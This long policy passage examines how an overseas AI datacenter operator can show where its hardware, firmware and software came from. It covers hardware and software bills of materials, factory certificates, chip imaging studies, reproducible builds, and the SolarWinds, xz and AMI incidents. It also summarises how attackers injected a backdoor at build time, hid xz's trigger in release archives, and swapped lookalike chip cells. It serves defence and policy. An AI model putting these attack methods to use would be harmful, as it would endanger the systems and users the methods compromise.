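The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a template for hardware bills of materials, *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), written by a working group of officials and technology companies. Each entry can include the maker's name, plant locations, part number and version, and production details such as the generation of chip technology.

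The lists are nested, so a server builder that buys a finished circuit board would list it as one part, with the board's components, including the management controller, beneath it. A ban on a chipmaker is hard to apply if the list stops at the board. CISA gives compliance with Section 889 as one use for the lists.

On its own, a bill of materials is only the builder's statement about its suppliers, but an inspector can check it by opening a server and comparing the chips with the list. A mismatch shows that the builder made an error or lied. Compiling the list requires cooperation from the builder and its suppliers, and many suppliers regard their own sources as trade secrets. Most of the cost is staff time spent collecting answers from several tiers of companies. An operator that buys a common model pays little, because the builder can give the same list to every customer.

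CISA's template is voluntary. It records a product at the time of sale, so later repairs are missing unless someone updates it. It can list the company that provided a part's firmware, but it does not cover where that firmware came from or how it was built.

The lists also tend to describe a model of server rather than an individual machine. One of CISA's data fields, for example, is the percentage of a part that comes from each supplier. If a builder buys 70 per cent of its power supplies from one company and 30 per cent from another, the buyer can learn both names from the list, but not which company made the power supplies in a given server.

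On 17 February 2026 the council that writes the US federal purchasing rules proposed barring agencies from buying products with chips traceable to the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban would start on 23 December 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). Bidders would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips came from before certifying compliance. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* lists acceptable methods, including checking a public list of banned companies, reviewing information from suppliers, and using commercial software that maps supply chains, none of which involves opening a product.

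The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that the costs could be substantial and that some companies may have to redesign products to replace banned chips. Server builders sell many of the same models to American agencies and to operators in Johor, so once a builder has traced the memory chips in a model for the US government, it could give the same answers to other buyers at almost no cost. It would make sense for a condition on foreign datacenters to use the rule's three company names and start date, since a different list would make builders do the tracing twice.

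### Factory certificates and serial registries

A factory certificate ties the parts list to one machine. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes a format for it, and Dell offers its own version for its servers. It works roughly like this:

1. On the production line, software reads the serial numbers of the main parts, such as the circuit board, processors, memory modules, drives and network cards.
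2. The builder puts that list into a certificate, together with the identity of a security chip soldered into the machine.
3. The builder signs the certificate with its private key.
4. On delivery, the buyer runs a program that reads the serial numbers again and compares them with the certificate. It also challenges the security chip to prove that this is the same machine.

A serial number match is good evidence that nobody swapped a listed part between the factory and the datacenter. It does not cover small unlisted components or alterations that leave the serial number unchanged. A technician can rewrite the serial numbers that memory and optical modules report, so a careful attacker could copy the old number onto a new part. Accelerators are much harder to imitate because they hold private keys.

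The certificate also relies on the factory's word about everything that happened earlier. If a board reached the server builder with an altered controller, the builder would unknowingly sign a certificate for it.

Only the builder can issue the certificate, and only during production. An operator with 1,000 older servers can still record their parts and check for later changes, but this would not reveal parts swapped earlier. Signing costs very little per machine. Maintenance is the recurring cost, because each repair changes the parts and someone trustworthy has to sign an updated list.

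A serial registry is a database in which a maker records each unit and its buyer. An inspector who sends in the serial numbers of 625 switches can learn whether the maker produced them, which models they are and where it sold them. The check is weak against copied numbers, because a fake switch with a genuine number would match the maker's records. A registry that also collects reports from operators could catch copies, because the same number would appear in two places. It would probably not have exposed the relabelled dummies alleged in the Super Micro case, because the real machines' owners in China would have been unlikely to report them.

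A database of a few million serial numbers is cheap to run, but makers would resist telling a government, or a rival's customer, who buys from them. They could avoid most of this disclosure by answering only yes or no when asked whether they sold the part with a given serial number to a claimed buyer.

### Seals and checks on arrival

A seal on a crate or server case helps show that nobody opened it in transit. The builder has to apply numbered seals and send the numbers separately, and the receiving staff have to check them against the seals before unpacking. Seals cost a few dollars each, so using several per server would add almost nothing to the price. They provide no evidence of what happened before the builder applied them.

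Petrie and Aarne note that skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War-era seals, but they think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a datacenter's accelerators without anyone noticing. They suggest combining seals with other protections, such as the cameras that most datacenters already have. Their argument is more reassuring about diversion, which is worthwhile only in bulk, than about espionage, where an attacker may need to open just one server in a well-chosen rack.

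For a strict buyer's routine, the most detailed recent text is a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, and it is meant to protect the most valuable AI models against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer would test a sample of the accelerators in three ways:

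- try to read an accelerator's protected memory from the server it sits in, which should fail;
- ask for an attestation report and check that its cryptographic proof is valid;
- try to load firmware without the manufacturer's signature, which the accelerator should reject.

Once an engineer has written the scripts, running these tests takes little more than machine time. The attestation test provides evidence of both origin and integrity. The other two show that the protections work, but a chip with a hidden flaw elsewhere could pass both.

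Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to control memory isolation and code checks, which some current products might struggle to do. They point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, both depend on security features in the server's main processor.

For critical hardware in general, the draft adds physical inspection by X-ray, material analysis and electrical testing, before first use and periodically afterwards. It would also have buyers keep an inventory of their direct suppliers, prefer manufacturers on qualified lists, and extend the security terms to subcontractors by contract. These measures would be expensive for an ordinary operator, and a foreign one that only wants to keep its chip licence has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. An AI company that stores its best model in the datacenter has much more reason to want them, and it could write the tests into its lease.

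The draft does not set a sample size. A random sample can reveal a bad batch but would probably miss a single altered machine or banned switch. If one accelerator among 8,000 is bad, the buyer would have to test 4,000 for a 50% chance of finding it. A quick check of every unit therefore protects better against a targeted attack than a thorough check of a few, and the attestation test is quick enough to run on all of them.

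### Taking a sample apart

A laboratory can open the server, photograph and X-ray its circuit boards, and compare them with a reference board from the builder. An extra chip, like the implants that news reports have alleged and server makers have denied, would show up as a difference. The laboratory can also remove a chip, open its package and read the markings on the silicon, which often include the designer's name. These markings are about the best evidence of origin available for a small component that has no cryptographic key.

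The builder has to supply the reference board and explain legitimate differences between production runs. Comparing boards need not damage them, but opening chips does. At the earlier assumption of $350,000 per server, sacrificing five whole servers out of 1,000 would cost $1.75 million, or 0.5 per cent of what the operator paid for all 1,000. Sacrificing only the boards that carry the controllers would cost far less.

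The markings are poor evidence that a chip is unaltered, because a chip factory, or someone who tampered with the design files on their way there, could change the circuit and leave the markings alone. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested whether a microscope could find such changes.

A research team had four chips from successive generations of chip technology, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the design files for each. Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. Part of the team made ten changes to the design files for each chip, adding four cells and replacing six. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team changed the files because it could not alter the finished chips. The rest of the team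 then looked for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing where they were.

To do this, they ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells were visible, then took thousands of images with an electron microscope. Software compared each cell in the images with the cell specified in the design file. The last column of the table gives results from a later study of the same images.

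| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Area imaged | Imaging time | False alarms, 2026 method (replaced cells only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 91 |

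The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust caused many of the false alarms, and the team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would help.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to test that hope. Their software compares the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed, but bright specks in the 65 nm images produced thousands of false alarms.

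They also found that better images would not solve the problem, because five pairs of cells in the 28 nm chip's library do different jobs but have identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries have one such pair each. In most of the pairs, the cells do opposite jobs, such as passing a signal on and inverting it. The 2023 team happened not to use any of these pairs.

Dorschel and colleagues swapped two lookalike cells in a 28 nm version of the design for Ibex, a small open-source processor, which made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the chip. A designer can prevent this particular attack by leaving the lookalike cells out, which increased the area by 0.013 per cent in their 28 nm test, but an inspector who receives the finished chip cannot do this.

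### Would this work on an AI accelerator?

The H100's main chip measures 814 mm². At the 28 nm chip's imaging speed, about 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need roughly 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to image it. The H100 has much finer features, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the time to about 14 years. Fifty microscopes could do that work in a little over three months.

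The false alarms would be a heavier burden. Even at the improved 28 nm rate of 91 per 0.96 mm², an H100 would produce about 77,000, which would take one person about eight months of full-time work to check at one minute each. The number could be much higher, since Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. Neither study tested anything smaller than 28 nm.

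More time and money could overcome some of these obstacles. A change to the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, would appear in every chip made from them, so a laboratory would need to examine only one or two chips per mask set. Methods that leave the chip intact either need a particle accelerator as a light source or do not show enough detail.

Access to the design files is a bigger obstacle. Nvidia would not give the layout of its main product to an inspector in Malaysia, nor would Huawei give its layouts to an American inspector. Even the public dataset from the 2023 study, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains only simplified versions of the design files. An inspector without the files could compare a suspect chip with one believed to be good, but would miss any change present in both.

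Imaging also cannot detect a backdoor that the maker put into the original design, because the finished chip would match its design file. Nvidia could therefore use imaging to check its factory's work, but nobody could use it to check whether Nvidia or Huawei had designed a backdoor into a chip.

Imaging management controllers is more realistic than imaging accelerators. If a 28 nm controller measured 50 mm², one microscope could image it in about 11 weeks. ASPEED, or a server builder with access to ASPEED's files, could image each version once and publish the result. Foreign operators could then rely on that result for any controller they could trace to the same masks, but they would again need the board assembler's reel logs to trace it.

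### Evidence by level

| Level | Evidence of origin | Evidence of integrity | Who must cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Invoices, waybills and receiving reports | Seals checked on arrival | Operator, sellers, carriers | Forged papers; resale |
| Rack | Serial numbers confirmed by the maker | Factory certificate compared with installed parts | Server builder, switch makers | Copied numbers; undocumented repairs |
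| Board | Nested bill of materials; reel logs | Photographs and X-rays compared with a reference board | Server builder, board assembler | Suppliers' secrecy; an altered reference board |
| Die | Markings on the silicon; a signature, if the chip has a key | Microscope images compared with design files | Chip designer | Destroys the sample; untested below 28 nm |

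## Checking where firmware and software came from

A microscope image of a management controller does not show its firmware, which usually sits in a separate memory chip. An administrator can replace that firmware over the network in minutes. Hardware inspection has the same limit for most equipment in the hall, because the equipment's behaviour depends on code that somebody wrote, compiled and sent to the site, often long after the hardware arrived.

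| Code | What it does | Typical suppliers | How often a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller firmware | Restarts the server remotely and replaces its other firmware | AMI, a US firmware company; server builders | A few times a year |
| Switch operating system | Directs traffic between servers | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco | Every few months |
| Accelerator driver | Lets programs use the accelerators | Nvidia, AMD | Every month or two |
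| Server operating system | Runs all other programs on the server | Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat | Weekly or more often |
| Cluster scheduler | Assigns customers' jobs to servers | Slurm and Kubernetes, both open source | Monthly |
| Remote-support tool | Lets a supplier's engineers log in to find faults | Server builders, switch makers | Often automatically |

Suppose the hall runs ten kinds of code and each gets a new version every two months. That makes 60 new versions a year, or about one every six days, so a software inspection is out of date within a week. Freezing the software would be worse, because old versions contain flaws that attackers know about. A condition on software therefore has to cover how updates reach the site. This is feasible because all 1,000 servers can run the same version, and a computer can check them all against a single fingerprint.

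### Signatures and parts lists

The oldest check is the maker's signature on the firmware. Many servers, switches and accelerators can reject firmware that their maker has not signed, which stops most people in a warehouse or at the datacenter operator from loading an altered version. A valid signature is evidence that someone with the maker's key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the code does. The check also depends on the maker keeping its key secret. In 2023 a ransomware gang published private firmware-signing keys stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI.

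A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program, most of which usually come from someone other than the seller. The current template is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies. The list should give the name, producer, version and fingerprint of each component, including the components of components. Whoever compiles the list should sign it and mark any missing item as unknown or deliberately withheld. Each update needs a new list. The template covers firmware, but it creates no legal duty.

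The template has no field for a producer's country. An operator whose licence barred Chinese software would have to look up every producer, and many open-source projects have no head office. Huawei's engineers have contributed a large amount of code to Linux, so a flat ban based on company headquarters would arguably exclude the operating system on almost every AI server. A better test for software is who controls the releases and who can push an update.

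### Signed build records

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that a machine runs, in a step called the build. The build system automatically signs a build record, which gives the version of the source code, the tools and instructions used, and the fingerprint of the resulting file. An inspector can compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the file on a server.

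An intruder who controls the build system can make it sign a false record. One defense is to run the build inside a protected area of a processor, so that the chip signs a record of the build's inputs and outputs. *Kettle* (2026) proposes such attested builds because many commercial programs come out slightly different each time they are compiled, so an inspector can't simply recompile a program and check that it matches the shipped version. With attested builds, the inspector has to trust the processor's maker. The software company also owns the machine, so it could attempt the physical attacks described earlier.

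### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent parties can then compile the code and compare their file's fingerprint with that of the maker's file, as British engineers tried to do with Huawei's code.

Real systems use fingerprint functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. A toy version shows the principle. Treat a firmware file as a row of five numbers, in which the first is the hour when someone compiled it and the others, 12, 5, 40 and 9, are the program. Start at zero. For each number, multiply the running total by 31, add the number and keep the last four digits. If the maker compiled the file at 14:00, the calculation is:

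0 × 31 + 14 = 14

14 × 31 + 12 = 446

446 × 31 + 5 = 13,831, leaving 3831

3831 × 31 + 40 = 118,801, leaving 8801

8801 × 31 + 9 = 272,840, leaving **2840**

A laboratory compiles the same source code at 10:00 the next morning and gets a different fingerprint, although the program is identical except for the hour recorded in the compiled file. The maker and the laboratories then agree to write 0 in place of the hour.

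| File | Numbers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's release, 14:00 | 14, 12, 5, 40, 9 | 2840 |
| Laboratory A's rebuild, 10:00 | 10, 12, 5, 40, 9 | 8756 |
| Maker's release, hour set to 0 | 0, 12, 5, 40, 9 | 3546 |
| Laboratory A's rebuild, hour set to 0 | 0, 12, 5, 40, 9 | 3546 |
| Laboratory B's rebuild, hour set to 0 | 0, 12, 5, 40, 9 | 3546 |
| File found on a server | 0, 12, 5, 41, 9 | 3577 |

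The three matches show that the maker's release came from the source code the laboratories compiled. The file on the server is different, and the operator has to explain why. In the toy version, an attacker could easily find another file with the fingerprint 3546, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Real builds also pick up differences from folder names, the order in which the computer reads files, and random numbers inside the compiler. Programmers know how to remove most of these differences, but often they don't bother. *No Snake Oil* (2026) tested two tools that automatically rebuild packages written in Python, the main programming language of AI. One reproduced 1,092 of the 7,106 releases it rebuilt (15.4 per cent) byte for byte, and the other 1,131 of 5,908 (19.1 per cent). On the releases that both tools rebuilt, the source files matched the published package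 in 83.9 per cent of cases for one tool and 93.8 per cent for the other. Most mismatches therefore probably have innocent causes, and an inspector who treated each one as tampering would raise thousands of false alarms.

Results are much better where a project insists on reproducibility. In May 2026, Debian, a major Linux distribution, began blocking new packages that its systems cannot reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers wrote in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions, but hoped their number would fall.

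An outsider also needs to know which source and tools the maker used. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls a build verifiable only if someone can work this out from the published file. Reproducibility brings users no benefit unless independent parties do the rebuilding, and very few do, according to *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025).

### Who supplies the reference values

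Anyone who checks an accelerator's firmware normally relies on Nvidia for the reference values. Checking other equipment likewise means relying on its maker and the maker's build machines. The maker of a management controller's firmware is often hard to identify, because server builders adapt AMI's firmware to their own models. The same AMI release can have a different fingerprint in each builder's servers.

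An operator without the maker's help can record a new machine's fingerprint and watch for changes, but, as with a list of parts, this misses any earlier alteration. Independent laboratories can derive the fingerprint from the source code if the maker lets them see it. They then have to trust their compilers, since an altered compiler could insert a backdoor into everything it builds. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes efforts to reduce this reliance on compilers by building a whole set of tools up from a tiny starting program, in one case of 357 bytes. Even then, someone has to read the source code and trust the processor. A government therefore has to trust someone, but it can choose whom and spread the trust over several parties who are unlikely to conspire.

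Few reference values can be traced to source code today, even in products built around attestation. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 programs that run in protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference value or a released file from which to calculate one. The team reproduced the reference values of ten programs, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers.

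The 91 per cent failure rate is mostly due to developers not publishing what an outsider needs to rebuild their programs. The team could try to rebuild only 27 programs, and succeeded with 37 per cent of them. Outsiders can't check the other 88 at all. This seems unlikely to change soon, since 10 of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed gave reproducibility no priority or had not considered it.

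### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors servers and switches and often has wide access to them. Intruders got into the machine that compiled it. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the intruders' tool looked for a running compiler every second. When the compiler started on Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. It first checked the original file's fingerprint, because a mismatched replacement could break the build and alert the developers. It restored the original when the compiler had finished, so anyone who read the stored source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

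SolarWinds then signed the compromised software and distributed it through its normal update service, according to Krebs on Security (2021). *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* dates the signed updates to March through May 2020. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them.

The backdoored update to SolarWinds' Orion software had a valid signature, and a bill of materials would have correctly named SolarWinds as the producer. An ordinary build record would have pointed to clean source code, because the attackers had compromised the build machine. Compiling the same source on a separate, clean machine would have produced a different fingerprint and exposed the backdoor, if Orion's builds were otherwise reproducible. Only SolarWinds or someone it trusted could have run this check, because Orion's source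 code is secret. A ban on Chinese vendors would have had no effect, since SolarWinds was American and the US government blamed Russian intelligence for the attack.

### The xz backdoor, 2024

Most Linux systems include xz, a free program for compressing data. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to some test machines took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The backdoor tampered with the program that handles remote logins, and Malka explains that it let an attacker with the right key run commands on the machine.

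One of the project's maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent about three years winning the trust needed to publish releases. Most of the malicious code sat inactive in the public source repository, disguised as test files. The line that activated it was only in the packaged source archives that Jia Tan built and signed for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so anyone reading the public repository would have missed it. Freund found the backdoor before most Linux distributions had adopted these versions outside their test releases.

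The signature was again genuine. The release would also have passed an ordinary reproducibility test, because a laboratory that compiled the released archive the same way Debian did would have got the same backdoored program. Malka points out that comparing the archive directly with the repository would raise many false alarms, because legitimate archives often contain extra files, such as manuals. He proposes compiling xz twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Since xz is reproducible and harmless extra files do not change the compiled program, a difference would be a good reason for suspicion.

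Malka's test would have missed the backdoor if Jia Tan had also put the activating line in the public repository. Only someone reading the code closely could have caught it then. A parts list would not have exposed the backdoor either, but once Freund had published, an operator with complete lists could have searched them for the two backdoored versions in minutes. Checking where a supplier is headquartered does not help with a contributor known only by a pseudonym.

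### The AMI firmware flaw, 2025

AMI's MegaRAC firmware runs the management controllers in servers from many builders. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in the firmware that let a remote attacker skip the login. The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and that an attacker who used it could control the server, change its firmware or permanently disable its circuit board. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that the controller works outside the operating system's control, so the usual network defences offer little protection once an attacker controls it.

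The UAE hosts some of the largest foreign AI datacenters, and its Cyber Security Council warned that the flaw affected servers from ASUS, Lenovo, HPE, ASRock and others. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be using. It was the first management controller flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

The flaw was a mistake by AMI, an American company, and not the result of tampering, so the signatures were valid and rebuilding the firmware from its source code would have reproduced the flaw. No provenance tool would have revealed it before Eclypsium did. Afterwards, the most useful tool was the parts list, because an operator that had bought ASUS servers might not have known that AMI wrote part of their firmware.

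After that, an operator also had to compare each controller's fingerprint with the builder's reference value, because an attacker who had already used the flaw could have left altered firmware behind. The fingerprint should come from a separate security chip, since a compromised controller can report a false one.

### Written assurances

The US government's response to SolarWinds relied largely on paperwork. From 2024, companies selling software to federal agencies had to assess themselves and sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices, such as separating and protecting the machines that build their software.

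On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks, and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their hardware and software. They may keep using the form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide an SBOM on request. In contracts for cloud platforms, Vought wants agencies to ask for a list of what is actually running.

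The reversal drew criticism from the software industry, which had to fill in the forms. Lipner, writing for the industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says the form was not especially burdensome because companies only had to state that they followed the practices. He expects separate agency forms to take more work than the single government-wide form did. Patrick Münch of Mondoo told Cyber Daily (2026) that the change was a "step backward at precisely the wrong moment". Mondoo sells vulnerability management software, so it has a commercial interest in strict rules. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers.

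Vought's criticism of the evidence is fair. SolarWinds could have signed such a form in good faith in 2020, when it did not know about the intruders. But the form addressed the right weakness, and Vought could have kept the common standard and asked for better proof, such as signed build records.

The decision makes it harder to impose software conditions abroad. If a licence required signed assurances from software makers, an operator in Johor would have to get documents that American agencies no longer have to collect and that suppliers now have less reason to keep ready. By contrast, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to prepare an SBOM as part of their technical documentation, with the main duties applying from December 2027. The big server and switch makers sell in Europe, so they will have to compile SBOMs anyway, although they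 need not publish them.

### What an operator could produce today

| Evidence | Who can supply it now | How an inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all firmware and system software, with versions and fingerprints | Operator | Read the fingerprints from a random sample of machines |
| Reference values for each version | Server builders, switch makers, Nvidia | Get them directly from the maker, not through the operator |
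| SBOMs for controller firmware, switches and the scheduler | Makers, if the purchase contract requires them | Search for known flaws and for items marked unknown or withheld |
| Independent rebuilds | Outside laboratories, mainly for open-source code | Compare the results of two laboratories |
| Log of updates and remote-support sessions | Operator | Match each change in the register to an entry |

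A small team could assemble the register and the log within weeks, and most of the work after that is automatic. Independent rebuilds of proprietary firmware are still missing, above all for management controllers. An operator could ask for open-source controller firmware in its next order, or a group of large buyers could pay a laboratory to rebuild AMI's firmware under a nondisclosure agreement.

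An AI company with valuable models may want stricter rules, such as those in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. On machines that handle those models, the standard would allow only code that the company has tested, signed and expressly permitted, and would keep software to the minimum necessary. These rules would block an unexpected update from a support tool, but not a backdoor that testing missed.

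Requiring a second approval for updates would reduce the risk from a compromised maker. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for special chips that would enforce AI agreements. The chips would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had authorised it. A datacenter could do the same for its controllers, with the operator or an outside laboratory signing after the maker. The second signer would need time to test each update, and delay is dangerous when the update repairs a flaw like AMI's. A workable condition would therefore limit that time, perhaps to 30 days for routine updates and three days for fixes to flaws that attackers are already using.

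## What checks on Huawei equipment have shown

Outsiders usually cannot rebuild a management controller's firmware from its source code to check what the maker shipped. Britain ran that kind of check on Huawei's telecom equipment for a decade. The United States and the European Union concentrated on removing Huawei's equipment from their networks. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised to give up Huawei equipment so it could buy American chips.

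### The British evaluation centre

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government about the risks of having its equipment in critical networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products it tested. The government created the oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

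An inspectorate owned by the company it inspects risks becoming a "friendly" auditor like the one prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Britain guarded against this in several ways. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and one in 2018. GCHQ led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. The government also paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year, and the firm found only minor lapses. In 2020, for example, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late.

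All the board's members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to each report, so the criticisms are hard to dismiss as the view of a hostile government.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of each of the next two years. It aimed to test every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it met this target.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Product builds matched to source code | Board's overall finding |
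|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

### Matching the shipped code to the source

Reading source code is useful only if the same code runs in the network. The centre's engineers therefore tried to compile Huawei's code and compare the result with the version operators had installed. Their test was looser than the bit-for-bit reproducible builds described earlier, because they accepted differences that Huawei could easily explain.

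The engineers first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all of the code, and the packages it delivered during 2017 all contained more code than the old ones. The engineers had therefore been inspecting incomplete code for about six years, even though they had security clearance, their own building and Huawei's formal cooperation.

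Even with the full code, rebuilding rarely worked. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some produced a different file each time. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. The engineers rebuilt one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that the operators did not have. The NCSC judged the exercise impractical "at any useful scale" until Huawei changed how it built software.

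Huawei improved, and by the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds to their source code, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). But Huawei achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. Huawei promised to make every official release for British carriers checkable from December 2020.

In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators ran five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on checks done in other countries.

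A government that wants to inspect datacenter firmware could avoid much of this trouble by having it checked before purchase. Britain let operators install Huawei's equipment first, then spent years asking for code that it could rebuild. A buyer has far more power before it signs the order, and it could refuse any controller firmware that an independent laboratory had not already rebuilt.

### What the engineers found

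The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were serious but basic, such as default passwords and flaws that let an attacker on the network overwrite a device's memory. The NCSC attributed the increase to better detection and a few badly written components, and did not think quality had fallen further.

OpenSSL is a widely used free library for encrypting traffic, and its users need to keep it up to date. According to the 2019 report, the software for Huawei's 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it also seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. A bill of materials that listed "OpenSSL" once would not have shown the number of copies, the different versions or the old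 flaws.

Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory, but in some places the code redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. Someone searching the source code for unsafe functions would see the approved name and miss the unsafe call. The engineers also examined the compiled program for a public-facing circuit board, where about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions. The oversight board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

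In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment that could be reached from ordinary users' connections, and operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its fix added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The board took this as a sign that Huawei's engineering processes were still deficient.

The NCSC said in both the 2019 and 2020 reports that it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference, and it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the 2019 flaws in Britain. This is good evidence that the centre had not found an obvious backdoor, but weaker evidence that there was none, because a skilled programmer can make a deliberate backdoor look like a mistake, and the code had hundreds of real mistakes to hide it among. An attacker might not have needed a backdoor when so many ordinary flaws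 were available.

The board compared Huawei with good industry practice and with Huawei's own rules, and found that it met neither. The reports do not show that Huawei's code was worse than its competitors', because no comparable British centre examined Ericsson's or Nokia's products.

The board formally advised the government's National Security Adviser that it could give only "limited assurance", meaning it could not say that the country had dealt with all the risks from Huawei in critical networks. In the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC added that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given a fairly good understanding of the defects in existing equipment. It expected new products to be harder to manage.

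Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) stressed the NCSC's view on state interference and described the company's products as more stable and reliable than the industry average. The company accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving it. The board saw no detailed plan for the money. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) praised Huawei for fixing individual problems, including every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but found no overall improvement in product quality.

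### Britain's decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the UK government still planned to manage the risk by letting operators use Huawei equipment, within limits, in less sensitive parts of their 5G networks. On 14 July it instead banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government expected this to delay the spread of 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, according to TechHQ's *Huawei to be stripped from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

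A change in US export rules triggered the ban, not the centre's findings. In May 2020 the United States tightened its foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. The NCSC concluded that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some of the redesigned products.

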